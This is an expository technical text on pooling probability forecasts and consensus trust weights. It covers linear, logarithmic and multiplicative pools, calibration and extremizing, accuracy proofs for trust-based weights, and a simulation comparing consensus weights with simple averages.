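A linear pool can also give the same answer whether averaging comes before or after updating on evidence, if its weights change with the evidence. Suppose two equally weighted forecasters give an event probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the evidence has a probability of 0.8 if the event happens and 0.2 if not. The first forecaster then gave the evidence a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the second gave it 0.32. With these as the new weights, the updated forecasts average to 0.68 × 0.941 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.80. The forecaster who gave the evidence a higher probability gains weight. In a group that uses consensus weights, members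 would have to revise their trust in one another each time new evidence arrived, which a fixed trust matrix does not allow.

A linear pool can keep the same weights after its members learn new evidence if they all gave that evidence the same probability beforehand. Gordienko and colleagues prove this and call such learning "fair". In their example, three people all give 0.7 to the claim that an ageing population is straining health care and pensions. They give 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 to the claim that this is true and new immigration policies are also needed. When they learn that the first claim is true, each divides by 0.7, and their probabilities for the need for new policies become about 0.857, 0.714 and 0.429. These average 0.667, the same as dividing the earlier average of 0.467 by 0.7. The three still agree on the other claims in their common ground, so they can go on learning in this way.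 The condition is demanding because a group usually most wants to learn the answers to questions on which its members disagree.

### Forecasters with different evidence

External Bayesianity concerns evidence that everyone shares. If members have separate evidence, even keeping a unanimous forecast can be a mistake. Suppose two forecasters start at 0.5, and each privately sees something four times as likely if the event happens as if it doesn't. Both now say 0.8. Someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would have odds of 4 × 4 = 16, or a probability of 0.94. Linear and logarithmic pools both give 0.8, whatever the weights.

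The multiplicative pool can. It multiplies the members' probabilities for each outcome, without any weights, and then rescales them:

p(s) = c × p₀(s) × p₁(s) × … × p_K(s).

The fixed distribution p₀ corrects for background information that the members share. If they start with no shared reason to favour any outcome, p₀ can be uniform, and for a yes-or-no question the rule multiplies their odds. Otherwise every forecast includes their common starting point, and p₀ has to remove the extra copies.

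Dietrich and List prove that multiplicative pooling is the only kind for which the result is the same whether one member learns something before pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. They first suppose that all members have uniform distributions, and call the group's forecast in that case p₀. They then treat each member's actual forecast as that member's private evidence, so the condition requires multiplying p₀ by each of these forecasts in turn.

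If the evidence is shared, however, the multiplicative pool counts it repeatedly. In the earlier example, pooling 0.8 and 0.2 gives even odds, and updating afterward gives 0.80. If both members update first, their odds are 16 and 1, which multiply to 16, or a probability of 0.94. Two forecasters who reached 0.8 by reading the same report deserve no more confidence than one. Dietrich and List therefore recommend logarithmic pooling for shared evidence and multiplicative pooling for private evidence. Most real groups have some of each, so neither recommendation fits them exactly, and measuring how much worse the wrong rule performs requires simulations.

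Bradley (2007), in *Consensus by Aggregation and Deliberation*, describes an extreme case. One person has observed A and gives B a probability of 0.3, while the other has observed B and gives A the same probability. Both therefore give 0.3 to "A and B", but if each knows what kind of observation the other made, their reports together show that A and B both happened.

| | A and B | Only A | Only B | Neither |
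|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Second person | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Any linear pool | 0.3 | 0.7w₁ | 0.7w₂ | 0 |
| After sharing what they know | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The multiplicative pool gives the right answer, because the members' zeros together rule out everything except "A and B". A logarithmic pool that admits zeros does the same. The definitions of both pools normally require all probabilities to be positive, because if every outcome received a zero from at least one member, there would be nothing left to rescale. Letting one member's zero rule out an outcome is useful here because the zeros come from observation. But if a member assigns a zero carelessly, no amount of evidence from the others can restore that outcome.

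The range of the individual forecasts can seem too narrow for the pooled forecast even when they are less extreme. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss the philosopher David Christensen's example of a doctor who is 97 per cent confident of the right dose and an equally qualified colleague who is 96 per cent confident. The colleague's opinion seems to be a reason for more confidence, but any average of the two is below 97 per cent. Multiplying the odds gives 99.9 per cent, which would be right if the doctors' grounds were entirely separate but far too high if both had looked in the same handbook. Extremizing, which moves an average towards 0 or 1 to correct its loss of calibration, gives a figure between the average and 99.9 per cent.

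### Agreement for conflicting reasons

The linear pool keeps any probability on which all members agree. Elkin and Pettigrew distinguish this from the weaker requirement that the group keep a complete distribution when members agree on all of it. The stronger requirement looks attractive, but Hill (2026), in *Confidence, aggregation and decision*, describes a central bank committee for which it seems wrong. Laura specialises in the labour market and Ray in real estate. They give these probabilities that an interest rate rise will have only a limited effect:

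| Limited effect on | Laura | Ray | Linear pool, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour market | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Real estate | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Both sectors | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Laura gets 0.09 because she is pessimistic about real estate, and Ray gets 0.09 because he is pessimistic about labour. Each is pessimistic only about the sector the other knows better. Economists and philosophers call this spurious unanimity. A linear pool returns 0.09 for the two sectors together, whatever the weights. If the committee used each member's probability for the sector they know better and treated the two effects as independent, it would get 0.81, and might well decide differently about the rise.

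The logarithmic pool also fails to use their expertise. With equal weights, it gives 0.5 for each sector and 0.25 for both, instead of 0.09. But it still assigns each person only one weight, so giving Laura more weight raises the probability for labour and lowers the probability for real estate. The probability for both never exceeds 0.25.

Under Hill's remedy, members report how confident they are in each judgement as well as the judgements themselves. To reach a consensus, they set aside the judgements they hold with least confidence until the rest are consistent. Laura can then keep her view on labour while giving way on real estate. Under particular assumptions about confidence, the procedure reproduces the linear pool. By the same reasoning, a single trust matrix is too coarse for a group with several specialities. A separate matrix for each question would only partly help, since the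 group would still have to make the resulting probabilities consistent and find a probability for "both".

### The rules side by side

The median is the middle forecast, or the midpoint of the two middle ones. A weighted median is the forecast at which the cumulative weight, counting up from the lowest forecast, first passes one half. In the running example, C's forecast of 0.3 has a weight of 0.2 and B's forecast of 0.6 has a weight of 0.311. These weights add up to 0.511, so the weighted median is 0.6. For it to be A's forecast of 0.9, A would need more than half of the weight.

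For a yes-or-no question, the median of an odd number of forecasts is externally Bayesian. Updating on shared evidence keeps the forecasts in the same order, so the middle forecaster stays in the middle. With an even number, the median is the average of the two middle forecasts, so, like the linear pool, it is not externally Bayesian. For three or more outcomes, the table's entries for the median apply when the organiser rescales the medians to sum to one.

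| | Linear | Logarithmic | Multiplicative | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a unanimous forecast | Yes, for every event | For complete distributions | No | For complete distributions |
| Stays within the range of forecasts | Yes | For yes-or-no questions | No | For yes-or-no questions |
| One member's zero is a veto | No | Yes, if the member has weight | Yes | No |
| Order of updating on shared evidence is irrelevant | No | Yes | No | For yes-or-no questions with an odd number of forecasters |
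| Keeps agreed independence | No | In some cases | In some cases | No |
| Result in the running example | 0.687 | 0.737 | 0.853 | 0.6 |

Dietrich and List report a proof by Genest and Wagner that all non-dictatorial linear, logarithmic and multiplicative pools can fail to preserve independence. In the example of the dry summer and the marathon, the logarithmic pool does keep the events independent if the forecasters consider only the four combinations of the two events, since it gives each combination 0.25. But it can fail when they divide a combination further. Suppose that two forecasters give every combination 0.25, but split "both happen" into two cases, to which one gives 0.2 and 0.05 and the other gives 0.05 and 0.2. The equally weighted logarithmic pool now gives "both" about 0.211 and each event about 0.474, whereas independence would require 0.224 for "both". The forecasters' disagreement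 about the two cases has lowered the pooled probability of "both", even though each of them gave it 0.25. A linear pool avoids this effect because it gives the same result however finely the forecasters divide the outcomes.

### Consensus iteration on another scale

The proofs about ranking, bounds and shifts in trust assumed that forecasters average probabilities. *Bregman Consensus* (Soklakov, 2026) shows that forecasters can average on another scale and end with the same consensus weights.

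Let g be the function that converts a probability to the new scale, such as p to log(p/(1 − p)). In each round, every forecaster converts the current forecasts with g, averages them using its shares of trust, and converts the result back. If y_i = g(p_i), the rule for the converted forecasts is

new y_i = T_i1 y₁ + T_i2 y₂ + … + T_iK y_K.

This is ordinary consensus iteration, so the converted forecasts approach w₁y₁ + … + w_Ky_K with w = wT. Converting back gives the consensus

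g⁻¹(w₁g(p₁) + … + w_Kg(p_K)).

For the running example on the log-odds scale, the forecasts are:

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.741 | 0.705 | 0.774 |
| 2 | 0.737 | 0.734 | 0.741 |
| Limit | 0.737 | 0.737 | 0.737 |

Soklakov also proves that the second-largest eigenvalue of T still sets the long-run speed of convergence, provided the forecasts stay away from the ends of the scale.

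The theorem covers whole distributions as well as single probabilities, and it has a geometric interpretation. A Bregman divergence is a measure of the difference between two forecasts, derived from a convex function F:

D(x, x′) = F(x) − F(x′) − (x − x′)F′(x′).

In each round, every forecaster moves to the point with the smallest trust-weighted total divergence from the current forecasts. Setting the derivative of that total to zero shows that this point is an average on the scale g = F′. If F(x) = x², the divergence is the squared difference and the result is the ordinary average. If F is the negative of entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, the scale is log-odds and the result is the logarithmic pool.

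Ranking preservation, the trust bounds and monotonicity in trust involve only T and w, so they carry over unchanged. The condition for equal weights also carries over, but equal weights no longer give the simple average of the forecasts. If all three forecasters received the same total trust, the log-odds consensus would be 0.642 instead of 0.6.

A given weight does have a different influence when log-odds are averaged. If C lowers its forecast from 0.3 to 0.0001, with its weight still 0.2, the linear consensus falls from 0.687 to 0.627, but the log-odds consensus falls from 0.737 to 0.345. The log-odds consensus approaches zero as C's forecast does, as long as C has any weight. An organiser who averages log-odds and relies on the upper trust bound to limit a forecaster's influence would therefore also need to limit how extreme the forecasts can be.

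Some scales are unsuitable for probabilities because the pooled probabilities of an event and its opposite don't sum to 1. Suppose two forecasters give an event probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4. Averaging the squares and taking the square root gives 0.632 for the event and, from forecasts of 0.2 and 0.6, 0.447 for its opposite, a total of 1.08. Averaging on the log-odds scale avoids this because an event and its opposite have log-odds of equal size and opposite sign.

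### What a weight means

Lehrer and Wagner's original theory presents the consensus as the best summary of everything the group knows. Baird (1985) rejected this in the title of an article, *Lehrer/wagner consensual probabilities do not adequately summarize the available information*. Bradley develops an objection of the same kind by asking which weights would match Bayes' rule. If i moves from its own forecast to a new one after hearing j's forecast, the weight on j must have been

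w = (i's new forecast − i's old forecast) / (j's forecast − i's old forecast).

With two forecasters, a weight of zero on j then means that i thinks j's forecast has no connection with the truth. But this interpretation fails in other cases. If j has the same information as i plus one more observation, i should adopt j's forecast. This leaves i with no weight, as if i's own judgement were worthless, when it is only out of date. If i thinks that j tends to be wrong, hearing 0.7 from j might move i from 0.5 to 0.4. The weight on j is then −0.5, which the trust matrix does not allow.

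Bradley's more serious objection concerns groups of three or more. Two scientists may report a high probability after running separate experiments or after running one together. Separate experiments should change a third member's opinion more, but the reports and the scientists' competence may be identical in both cases. Bradley grants that people could adjust their weights for this. They could, for example, divide one share of trust between two scientists who used the same data. This prevents double counting, but no choice of weights can raise the average above the more confident scientist's probability, even when the experiments were separate.

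In *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling*, Romeijn (2020) asks what someone who uses linear pooling must believe. For two people and one claim, there is always a set of beliefs for which pooling agrees with Bayes' rule. One requirement is that, before hearing the other person's forecast, you expect it to equal your own on average.

The weight is easiest to interpret when the other person is nearly certain that the claim is true or nearly certain that it is false. It then equals the probability that they will call the claim true if it is true, minus the probability that they will call it true if it is false. Romeijn takes this quantity, "truth-conduciveness", from work on Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns how reliably a majority of jurors finds the truth. Trust could therefore be measured by estimating how likely the person is to call the claim false if it is true,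 and how likely they are to call it true if it is false, then subtracting both probabilities from one.

For example, suppose you give the claim a probability of 0.6 and answer the two questions with 0.2 and 0.3, so the weight is 0.5. If the other person calls the claim true, Bayes' rule gives (0.6 × 0.8)/(0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.8. Pooling 0.6 with a forecast of 1 at equal weights also gives 0.8. If they call it false, both methods give 0.3. But the match depends on your own forecast. If you start at 0.5 with the same two answers, Bayes' rule gives 0.727 and pooling gives 0.75, because you no longer expect the other person's forecast to equal yours on average. Anyone who uses the two questions should therefore check that the answers fit the respondent's own forecast.

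This improves on treating trust as a bare number, because people can state what their trust means and others can test it. Romeijn compares this interpretation with several older ones. One takes the weight to be the probability that a forecaster is correct, but it is unclear what would make a forecast of 0.6 correct. Another uses a measure of accuracy, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues do when they derive trust from squared errors. Such weights are easy to compute, but they summarise past performance rather than what members believe about one another.

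The new reading does not yet extend to a whole trust matrix. Romeijn can rewrite a pool of several forecasters as a series of pools with one forecaster at a time, but the pairwise weights then depend on the order and contain hidden assumptions about how the forecasters' opinions are related. Bradley raises the same objection. In *A Pragmatic Argument against Equal Weighting*, Nissan-Rozen and Spectre argue that giving someone at least as much weight as yourself should commit you to certain practical choices, and that linear pooling is incompatible with even a minimal commitment of this kind.

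Followers of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who holds that people should reach consensus by giving reasons, object to any use of weights. They argue that if the members could still discuss why they trust one another, averaging discards those reasons, and nobody has to accept the result. If the members have nothing left to say, they could just as well leave the question open until they learn more. The first point is a good reason to talk before averaging, but the second has little force for a group that must act by a deadline, since leaving the question open is then also a decision.

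Many of these difficulties arise because a probability is supposed to reflect evidence. Wagner notes that the same mathematics applies when members propose how to divide a fixed sum of money among several projects. A budget has no likelihood ratios or independent events to preserve, and a weight can be a member's share of influence over the decision. Dietrich and List similarly defend linear pooling as a fair procedure but not as a way to combine evidence. Rejecting it for combining evidence is too strong as a general rule for forecasts, because Romeijn's construction describes beliefs that would justify the average. A group still has to check whether it holds those beliefs.

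## Proofs about accuracy: when trust weights give a better forecast

The proofs so far show how final weights follow from trust, and they hold whether or not the forecasters deserve that trust. Suppose the three forecasters in the running example are estimating a quantity, such as next month's rainfall. Each estimate is the true value plus an error, and the errors average zero and are unrelated to one another. A forecaster's mean squared error is the average of its squared errors over many estimates. The pool's mean squared error is then the sum of the individual ones, each multiplied by the square of that forecaster's weight. With the usual consensus weights of 22/45, 14/45 and 9/45, the result depends on who is accurate:

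| Mean squared errors of A, B and C | Consensus | Simple average |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 and 6 | 0.77 | 1.11 |
| 6, 3 and 1 | 1.76 | 1.11 |

Ranking preservation applies in both rows, so in the second the least accurate forecaster gets the most weight. A proof that consensus improves accuracy therefore needs an assumption about how trust relates to errors.

### The best weights for two forecasters

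Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, combined two sets of airline passenger forecasts, using past errors to set the weights. They found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set.

Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the two forecasters' errors, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors. If neither forecaster is too high or too low on average, the best weight for the first is, in the notation of Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*,

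w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

The second forecaster gets 1 − w. With error sizes of 1 and 2, the better forecast alone has a mean squared error of 1, and the combinations compare as follows:

| Correlation | Best weight for the better forecaster | Error with the best weight | Error with a weight of 0.8 | Error of the simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
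| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.75 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | 0.80 | 1.31 | 2.05 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the less accurate forecast should get no weight. This happens, for instance, when its author copies the better forecast and adds unrelated noise, so it contains nothing new. At a correlation of 0.8, the less accurate forecast's best weight is −1/3. The two forecasts then tend to err in the same direction, the less accurate one by more, so the truth probably lies on the far side of the better forecast from the other one. If the better forecast is 10 and the other is 14, the best combination is 4/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 14, or about 8.7.

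Consensus iteration cannot produce 8.7, because its weights are never negative. Giving the better forecaster all the weight minimizes its error, but that error is 1 instead of 0.8.

This limit reduces accuracy less in practice than in theory, because negative weights are hard to estimate. With a correlation of 0.95 and error sizes of 1 and 1.1, the first forecaster's best weight is 1.375, but it falls to 0 if the second forecaster's error size is really 0.95. Radchenko and colleagues show that setting negative weights to zero can improve a forecast by making the estimated weights more stable. In their simulations, however, zero was rarely the best cutoff.

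### Trust measured from past errors

The scheme of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues connects trust to accuracy, because each owner tests all the models on its own training data. The models predict numbers, such as house prices, and the owner tests them only on the N cases most similar to the new one. If MSE_ij is the mean squared error of model j on owner i's cases, the trust shares are

T_ij = (1/MSE_ij) / (1/MSE_i1 + … + 1/MSE_iK).

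Models with mean squared errors of 1, 2 and 4 would get shares of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The owners recalculate the shares for every new case, so a model can have a high weight for small flats and a low one for large houses.

Their Theorem 3.5 describes what happens as the owners' datasets grow. The owners may hold different mixes of cases, but similar cases must have the same distribution of outcomes for everyone. Each model must also settle on a fixed, continuous prediction function. N has to grow more slowly than the datasets, so that the chosen cases become ever more similar to the new one. Every owner's measurement of model j then approaches the same number, MSE_j, the model's expected squared error on the new case. The consensus weights approach

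w_j = (1/MSE_j) / (1/MSE₁ + … + 1/MSE_K).

The last step follows from the trust bounds, because once every entry in column j is close to this value, w_j must be too.

The assumption that models settle excludes any model that memorises noisy training data. Such a model makes no errors on its owner's cases, however many there are, so the owner would place all its trust in that model.

In the limit, every row of T is the same, so the forecasters agree after one round and further rounds change nothing. The theorem therefore supports weighting by inverse squared error but gives no reason to repeat the averaging. Repetition can matter only while the forecasters have too little data to agree, and for that case Mendler-Dünner and colleagues rely on benchmark tests.

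Theorem 3.6 states when these weights are the best possible. A model's residual is the outcome minus the model's prediction. Suppose that, for cases near the new one, every model's residuals average zero and no two models have correlated residuals. The pool's expected squared error is then

w₁²V₁ + … + w_K²V_K,

where V_j is the variance of model j's residual. This is smallest when each weight is proportional to 1/V_j, and V_j approaches MSE_j as the cases get closer to the new one. For two models with error sizes of 1 and 2, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, as in Bates and Granger's formula with no correlation.

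### Noise that all the forecasters share

The models' residuals are probably correlated. Two similar houses can sell for different prices for reasons that no model can predict. Each residual is the sum of this noise and the model's own error, which is the gap between its prediction and the average price of such houses. The noise in a given house's price is the same for every model, so it pushes all their residuals for that house in the same direction.

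The residuals are uncorrelated only if the models' own errors are negatively correlated by exactly enough to cancel the noise. With K models, this requires the average variance of their own errors to be at least K − 1 times the variance of the noise, or nine times for ten models.

Even this becomes impossible in the limit that the theorem describes. If a continuous model is right on average in ever smaller neighbourhoods of the new case, its error at that case must be zero. When outcomes are noisy, only the shared noise is left in the residuals, so they are perfectly correlated and the theorem's assumptions cannot hold. When there is no noise, every MSE_j is zero and the weights are undefined. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that independence is hard to check, and suggest that it may hold approximately for different models built from independent data.

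A better justification assumes only that the models' own errors are uncorrelated. Because the weights sum to one, the noise adds the same amount to every pool's squared error, so the best weights depend only on the models' own errors. But the trust formula includes the noise in every MSE_j, which makes its weights more equal than the best weights.

The effect is large for yes-or-no events. Suppose an event has a 50 per cent chance of happening, and two forecasters typically miss this chance by 0.1 and 0.2, with unrelated errors. The outcome is always 0 or 1, so the noise has a variance of 0.25, and the forecasters' mean squared errors are 0.26 and 0.29. Their trust weights are then almost equal:

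| | Weights | Mean squared distance from the true chance |
|---|---|---|
| Best weights | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.0080 |
| Inverse squared error | 0.53 and 0.47 | 0.0117 |
| Equal weights | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.0125 |

Inverse-error trust achieves only about a sixth of the possible improvement over the simple average.

### When imperfect weights beat equal weights

Groups rarely know the best weights, so it helps to know how wrong the weights can be before the simple average does better. Klein and Sprenger (2013), in *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments*, start with unbiased forecasters whose errors are uncorrelated. The best weights are then proportional to one divided by each forecaster's error variance. They prove that unequal weights beat the simple average if either of these conditions holds:

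- The weights rank the forecasters correctly, and the ratio between any two weights is no greater than the ratio between the best weights.
- Every forecaster's weight lies between 1/K and its best weight.

The first condition applies to weights that shared noise has made more equal. Noise in the outcomes adds the same amount to every model's error variance, which brings the ratios between the variances closer to one but keeps their order. So if the models' own errors are unbiased and uncorrelated, and the owners have enough data to measure them, inverse-error trust beats the simple average however noisy the outcomes are.

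The second condition allows some ranking mistakes. If the best weights are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, a group might use 0.35, 0.39 and 0.26, which puts the second-best forecaster first. With error variances of 2, 2.5 and 10, the group's weights give a mean squared error of 1.30, compared with 1.61 for the simple average and 1.00 for the best weights.

Both conditions hold for the consensus weights if they hold for every forecaster's shares of trust. For the first condition, if every forecaster trusts A at least as much as B but no more than r times as much, then w_A lies between w_B and r × w_B, by the same argument as for ranking preservation. For the second, if every forecaster's share for j lies between 1/K and j's best weight, then so does w_j, by the trust bounds.

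In the running example with error variances of 1, 3 and 6, the best weight ratios are 3 for A to B, 2 for B to C and 6 for A to C. No row of the trust matrix exceeds these ratios or reverses the order, so the consensus had to be more accurate than the simple average. The guarantee requires even the least accurate forecaster to give itself no more weight than it gives the others. If every forecaster ranks itself first, the individual shares fail the first condition, although the consensus weights may still satisfy it.

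When forecasters have similar skill, weights can easily be too unequal. With error sizes of 1 and 1.1, the better forecaster's best weight is about 0.55, and any weight above 0.6 is less accurate than equal weighting. Even the best weights lower the mean squared error by less than 1 per cent. With error sizes of 1 and 2, any weight between 0.5 and 1 on the better forecaster is more accurate than equal weighting.

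Klein and Sprenger then allow forecasters to be biased. If all forecasters have the same bias, it adds the same amount to the squared error of every pool, so the comparison doesn't change. If the biases differ, weights that meet either condition still beat equal weights as long as the weighted bias is smaller in absolute value than the average bias. They state in a corollary that this holds when better forecasters are less biased, although the inequality is printed the wrong way round.

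Bias can reverse the result if the weights reflect only consistency. If the forecaster with an error size of 1 also overestimates by 2 on average, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give a mean squared error of 3.36, compared with 2.25 for the simple average. Trust based on squared errors avoids this mistake because the bias raises that forecaster's mean squared error to 5, above the other forecaster's 4.

Correlated errors make both kinds of average less accurate, but unequal weights can still be more accurate than equal ones. Klein and Sprenger prove this for weights that meet either condition, provided that no two errors are negatively correlated and that the errors of better forecasters vary less closely with other members' errors. The second requirement fails if the best forecasters all use the same source. Suppose A and B always make the same error, with a variance of 1, while C's error is independent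 of theirs and has a variance of 1.5. Inverse-error weights are 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4, and give a mean squared error of 0.656, compared with 0.611 for the simple average. These weights correctly reflect each forecaster's accuracy but count A and B's shared information twice.

Klein and Sprenger also consider forecasters who rate themselves against an imagined typical colleague with error variance s². Forecaster i claims the weight it would deserve in a group with K − 1 such colleagues,

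s² / (s² + (K − 1)σ_i²),

and the group rescales the claims to sum to one. With error sizes of 1 and 2, the weights are 0.71 and 0.29 if s² is 1, and 0.62 and 0.38 if s² is 4. The lower everyone's opinion of the typical colleague, the closer the weights are to equal, and the mean squared error rises from 0.84 to 0.97. Shared overconfidence thus wastes information about skill, but leaves the pool no worse than the simple average. This depends on everyone using the same s², so it offers no protection against one member who exaggerates, as C did by raising its self-trust.

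### Large groups

Golub and Jackson ask whether a group's consensus gets arbitrarily close to the truth as the group grows, which is a less demanding standard than having the best weights. Members start with independent beliefs between 0 and 1, each right on average and with variance of at least some fixed positive amount. They prove that the consensus approaches the truth if and only if the largest consensus weight approaches zero.

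A belief between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 1/4. The variance of the consensus is therefore at most (w₁² + … + w_K²)/4, which is no more than a quarter of the largest weight. If the largest weight is 0.02, the consensus has a typical error of at most about 0.07. But a member whose weight stays at 0.3 adds 0.09 times its own error variance to the variance of the consensus, however many others join.

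By the trust bounds, if the largest share of trust that anyone gives to any member, including themselves, approaches zero as the group grows, the largest weight does too. If everyone gives A at least 0.1 however large the group becomes, A's weight cannot fall below 0.1, and the group cannot rely on reaching the truth. The upper bound can be far above the actual weights. If each member keeps half of their trust and spreads the other half evenly over the group, the bound stays above 0.5 even though every weight is 1/K.

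A small group can have the same effect as a single leader. Suppose everyone outside the small group gives its members a combined share of at least α of their trust. If W is the small group's combined weight, then w = wT implies that W ≥ α(1 − W), and so W ≥ α/(1 + α). For example, suppose one leader spreads its trust evenly over all K people, including itself, and everyone else splits their trust equally between themselves and the leader. Then α is 1/2, so the leader's weight is at least 1/3. Its exact weight is K/(3K − 2), which approaches 1/3 as K grows.

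The argument also works for powers of T, so the attention can be indirect. Golub and Jackson call such groups prominent, and the short version of their paper gives two conditions that together prevent the problem. No small group may receive far more trust from the rest than it gives them, and every small group above a certain size must give some minimum amount of trust to the rest.

A group can meet this standard and still use its information poorly. According to Golub and Jackson, DeMarzo and colleagues showed that the consensus of a group of fixed size is optimal only under a "knife-edge" restriction on the weights. If all three forecasters in the running example were equally accurate, their unequal weights would make the consensus only as accurate as a simple average of 2.7 such forecasters.

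Independence matters more than the weights in a large group. If every member's error has variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the consensus has variance

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²(w₁² + … + w_K²).

The second term can approach zero as the group grows, but the first does not change. With a correlation of 0.2, even an infinitely large group has a typical error 45 per cent as large as one member's.

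The theorem also assumes that everyone starts with a belief. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) examines networks in which some people start with no opinion. The weight of an informed person's signal then depends on how much of the network is associated with it, including the contacts of those without an initial opinion. Networks that would reach the truth in the standard model may use only a fraction of the available signals.

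### Why averages of calibrated forecasts are underconfident

Forecasts can be well calibrated individually but not after averaging. Suppose it rains on half of all days. A gives rain a probability of 0.9 on half of the days and 0.1 on the rest, while B knows nothing about the weather and always says 0.5. Both are calibrated, because it rains as often as each of them says:

| A | B | Simple average | How often it rains |
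|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 10% |

The average is underconfident, meaning it is too close to the overall frequency of rain. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would reduce the problem, giving forecasts of 0.82 and 0.18, but only a weight of zero for B would remove it.

In *Combining probability forecasts*, Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved that a weighted average of different calibrated probability forecasts is never calibrated if at least two of them have positive weight. Satopää and Ungar (2015) extended the result to forecasts of any quantity, such as economic growth, in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*.

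A weighted average of calibrated forecasts is not itself calibrated if the forecasts differ. To prove this, let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. If a forecast X is calibrated, the average of Y × X equals the average of X², because Y averages X on the occasions when the forecast is X. For a pool P of calibrated forecasts, the average of Y × P is therefore the weighted average of the members' mean squared forecasts. If P were calibrated, this would also equal the average of P². But the average of P² is smaller, because the square of an average is smaller than the average of the squares when the forecasts differ. In the rain example, the average of Y × P is 0.33 and the average of P² is 0.29.

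Bates and Granger's formula can remove the problem in this example. A's and B's errors relative to the actual outcome have sizes of 0.3 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.6, so the best weight for A is 1. But when each forecaster knows something the other doesn't, no choice of weights is enough. In the earlier example of private evidence, two forecasts of 0.8 together justified 0.94, but any weighted average of them is 0.8.

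Satopää and Ungar distinguish reducing measurement error from combining information. If each forecast is the truth plus independent noise, averaging helps because the noise partly cancels. A calibrated forecast instead reflects only what the forecaster knows, and averaging it with others dilutes that knowledge. They argue that a pool that combines its members' information should vary at least as much as the most variable calibrated forecast. A's forecasts have a variance of 0.16, but the simple average has a variance of only 0.04, and the median has the same weakness.

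Extremizing can correct the underconfidence. If m is the overall frequency of the event, or the long-run average of a quantity, a simple version replaces the pooled forecast p with

m + a(p − m),

where a is greater than one. In the rain example, m is 0.5 and a = 2 turns 0.7 and 0.3 into 0.9 and 0.1, which are calibrated.

The forecast should move away from m, even when that means moving away from the nearer of 0 and 1. Satopää and Ungar give the example of a region where it rains on 20 per cent of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 0.3. Extremizing should raise this forecast because it is above the usual 20 per cent. Moving it towards zero would remove the information it contains.

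The simple formula can produce probabilities below 0 or above 1. Ranjan and Gneiting avoid this by putting the weighted average through a beta distribution's cumulative distribution function, an adjustable curve that runs from 0 to 1. With both parameters set to 5, an average of 0.7 becomes about 0.90.

The right amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. If calibrated forecasters share all their information, their average needs no correction. If individual forecasters are overconfident, averaging may already offset some of that overconfidence, and extremizing could make the forecast worse. An organiser can estimate the correction from past questions with known outcomes, but a group that relies on mutual trust because it has no such questions would have to guess. Extremizing also gives up unanimity, since the combined forecast may be 0.9 even when every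 forecaster says 0.7.

*Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* proposes removing some of the forecasts instead. Suppose five forecasters give probability distributions for inflation with means of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 per cent, each with a variance of 1. The equally weighted pool has a variance of 3, because it includes the disagreement between the forecasters as well as their own uncertainty. Removing the highest and lowest forecasts reduces the variance to about 1.7, which helps if the pool is underconfident. If the forecasters are overconfident and agree too closely, the paper recommends removing forecasts from the middle. In this example, removing the middle forecast raises the variance to 3.5.

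Trimming cannot help when everyone forecasts 0.8 from separate evidence, because the remaining forecasts are still 0.8. It can also override the trust weights. In the running example, removing the highest and lowest forecasts would leave only B's 0.6 and give no weight to A, the most trusted member.

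## Simulations and benchmark tests of consensus weights

The limit theorem for error-based trust applies when the owners have so much data that they agree after one round of averaging. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also tested the rule with limited data, where the owners disagree and repeated averaging can change the result.

### Five linear models and a curve

In an artificial test, the outcome depended on two inputs and followed an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Five owners each fitted a linear model to 200 noisy training cases, with each owner's cases clustered in a different area. A linear model can match a short stretch of the curve but not all of it, so each model was accurate only near its own data.

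For each of 200 test points, every owner set its trust using its five nearest training cases. The averaging then ran until the predictions agreed, which took about 20 rounds.

| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Consensus weights | 0.00046 |
| Weights equal to average trust | 0.009 |
| Weights from each model's average error across owners | 0.01 |
| Simple average | over 0.023 |
| Best single model | 0.05 |

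The consensus was typically off by about 0.02, and the simple average by about 0.15. The simple average was more accurate only near three places where the models' errors happened to cancel.

Part of this advantage comes from changing the weights from point to point. Any fixed weighted average of linear models is linear, so no fixed weights could have followed the curve. The more than fiftyfold improvement over the simple average therefore combines the effects of local weights and consensus iteration.

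### What repeated averaging adds

The comparison with average trust isolates the effect of iterating, because both methods start from the same trust matrix at each test point. Iterating cut the mean squared error about twentyfold, from 0.009 to 0.00046. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call this remarkable and say that a theoretical understanding is still missing.

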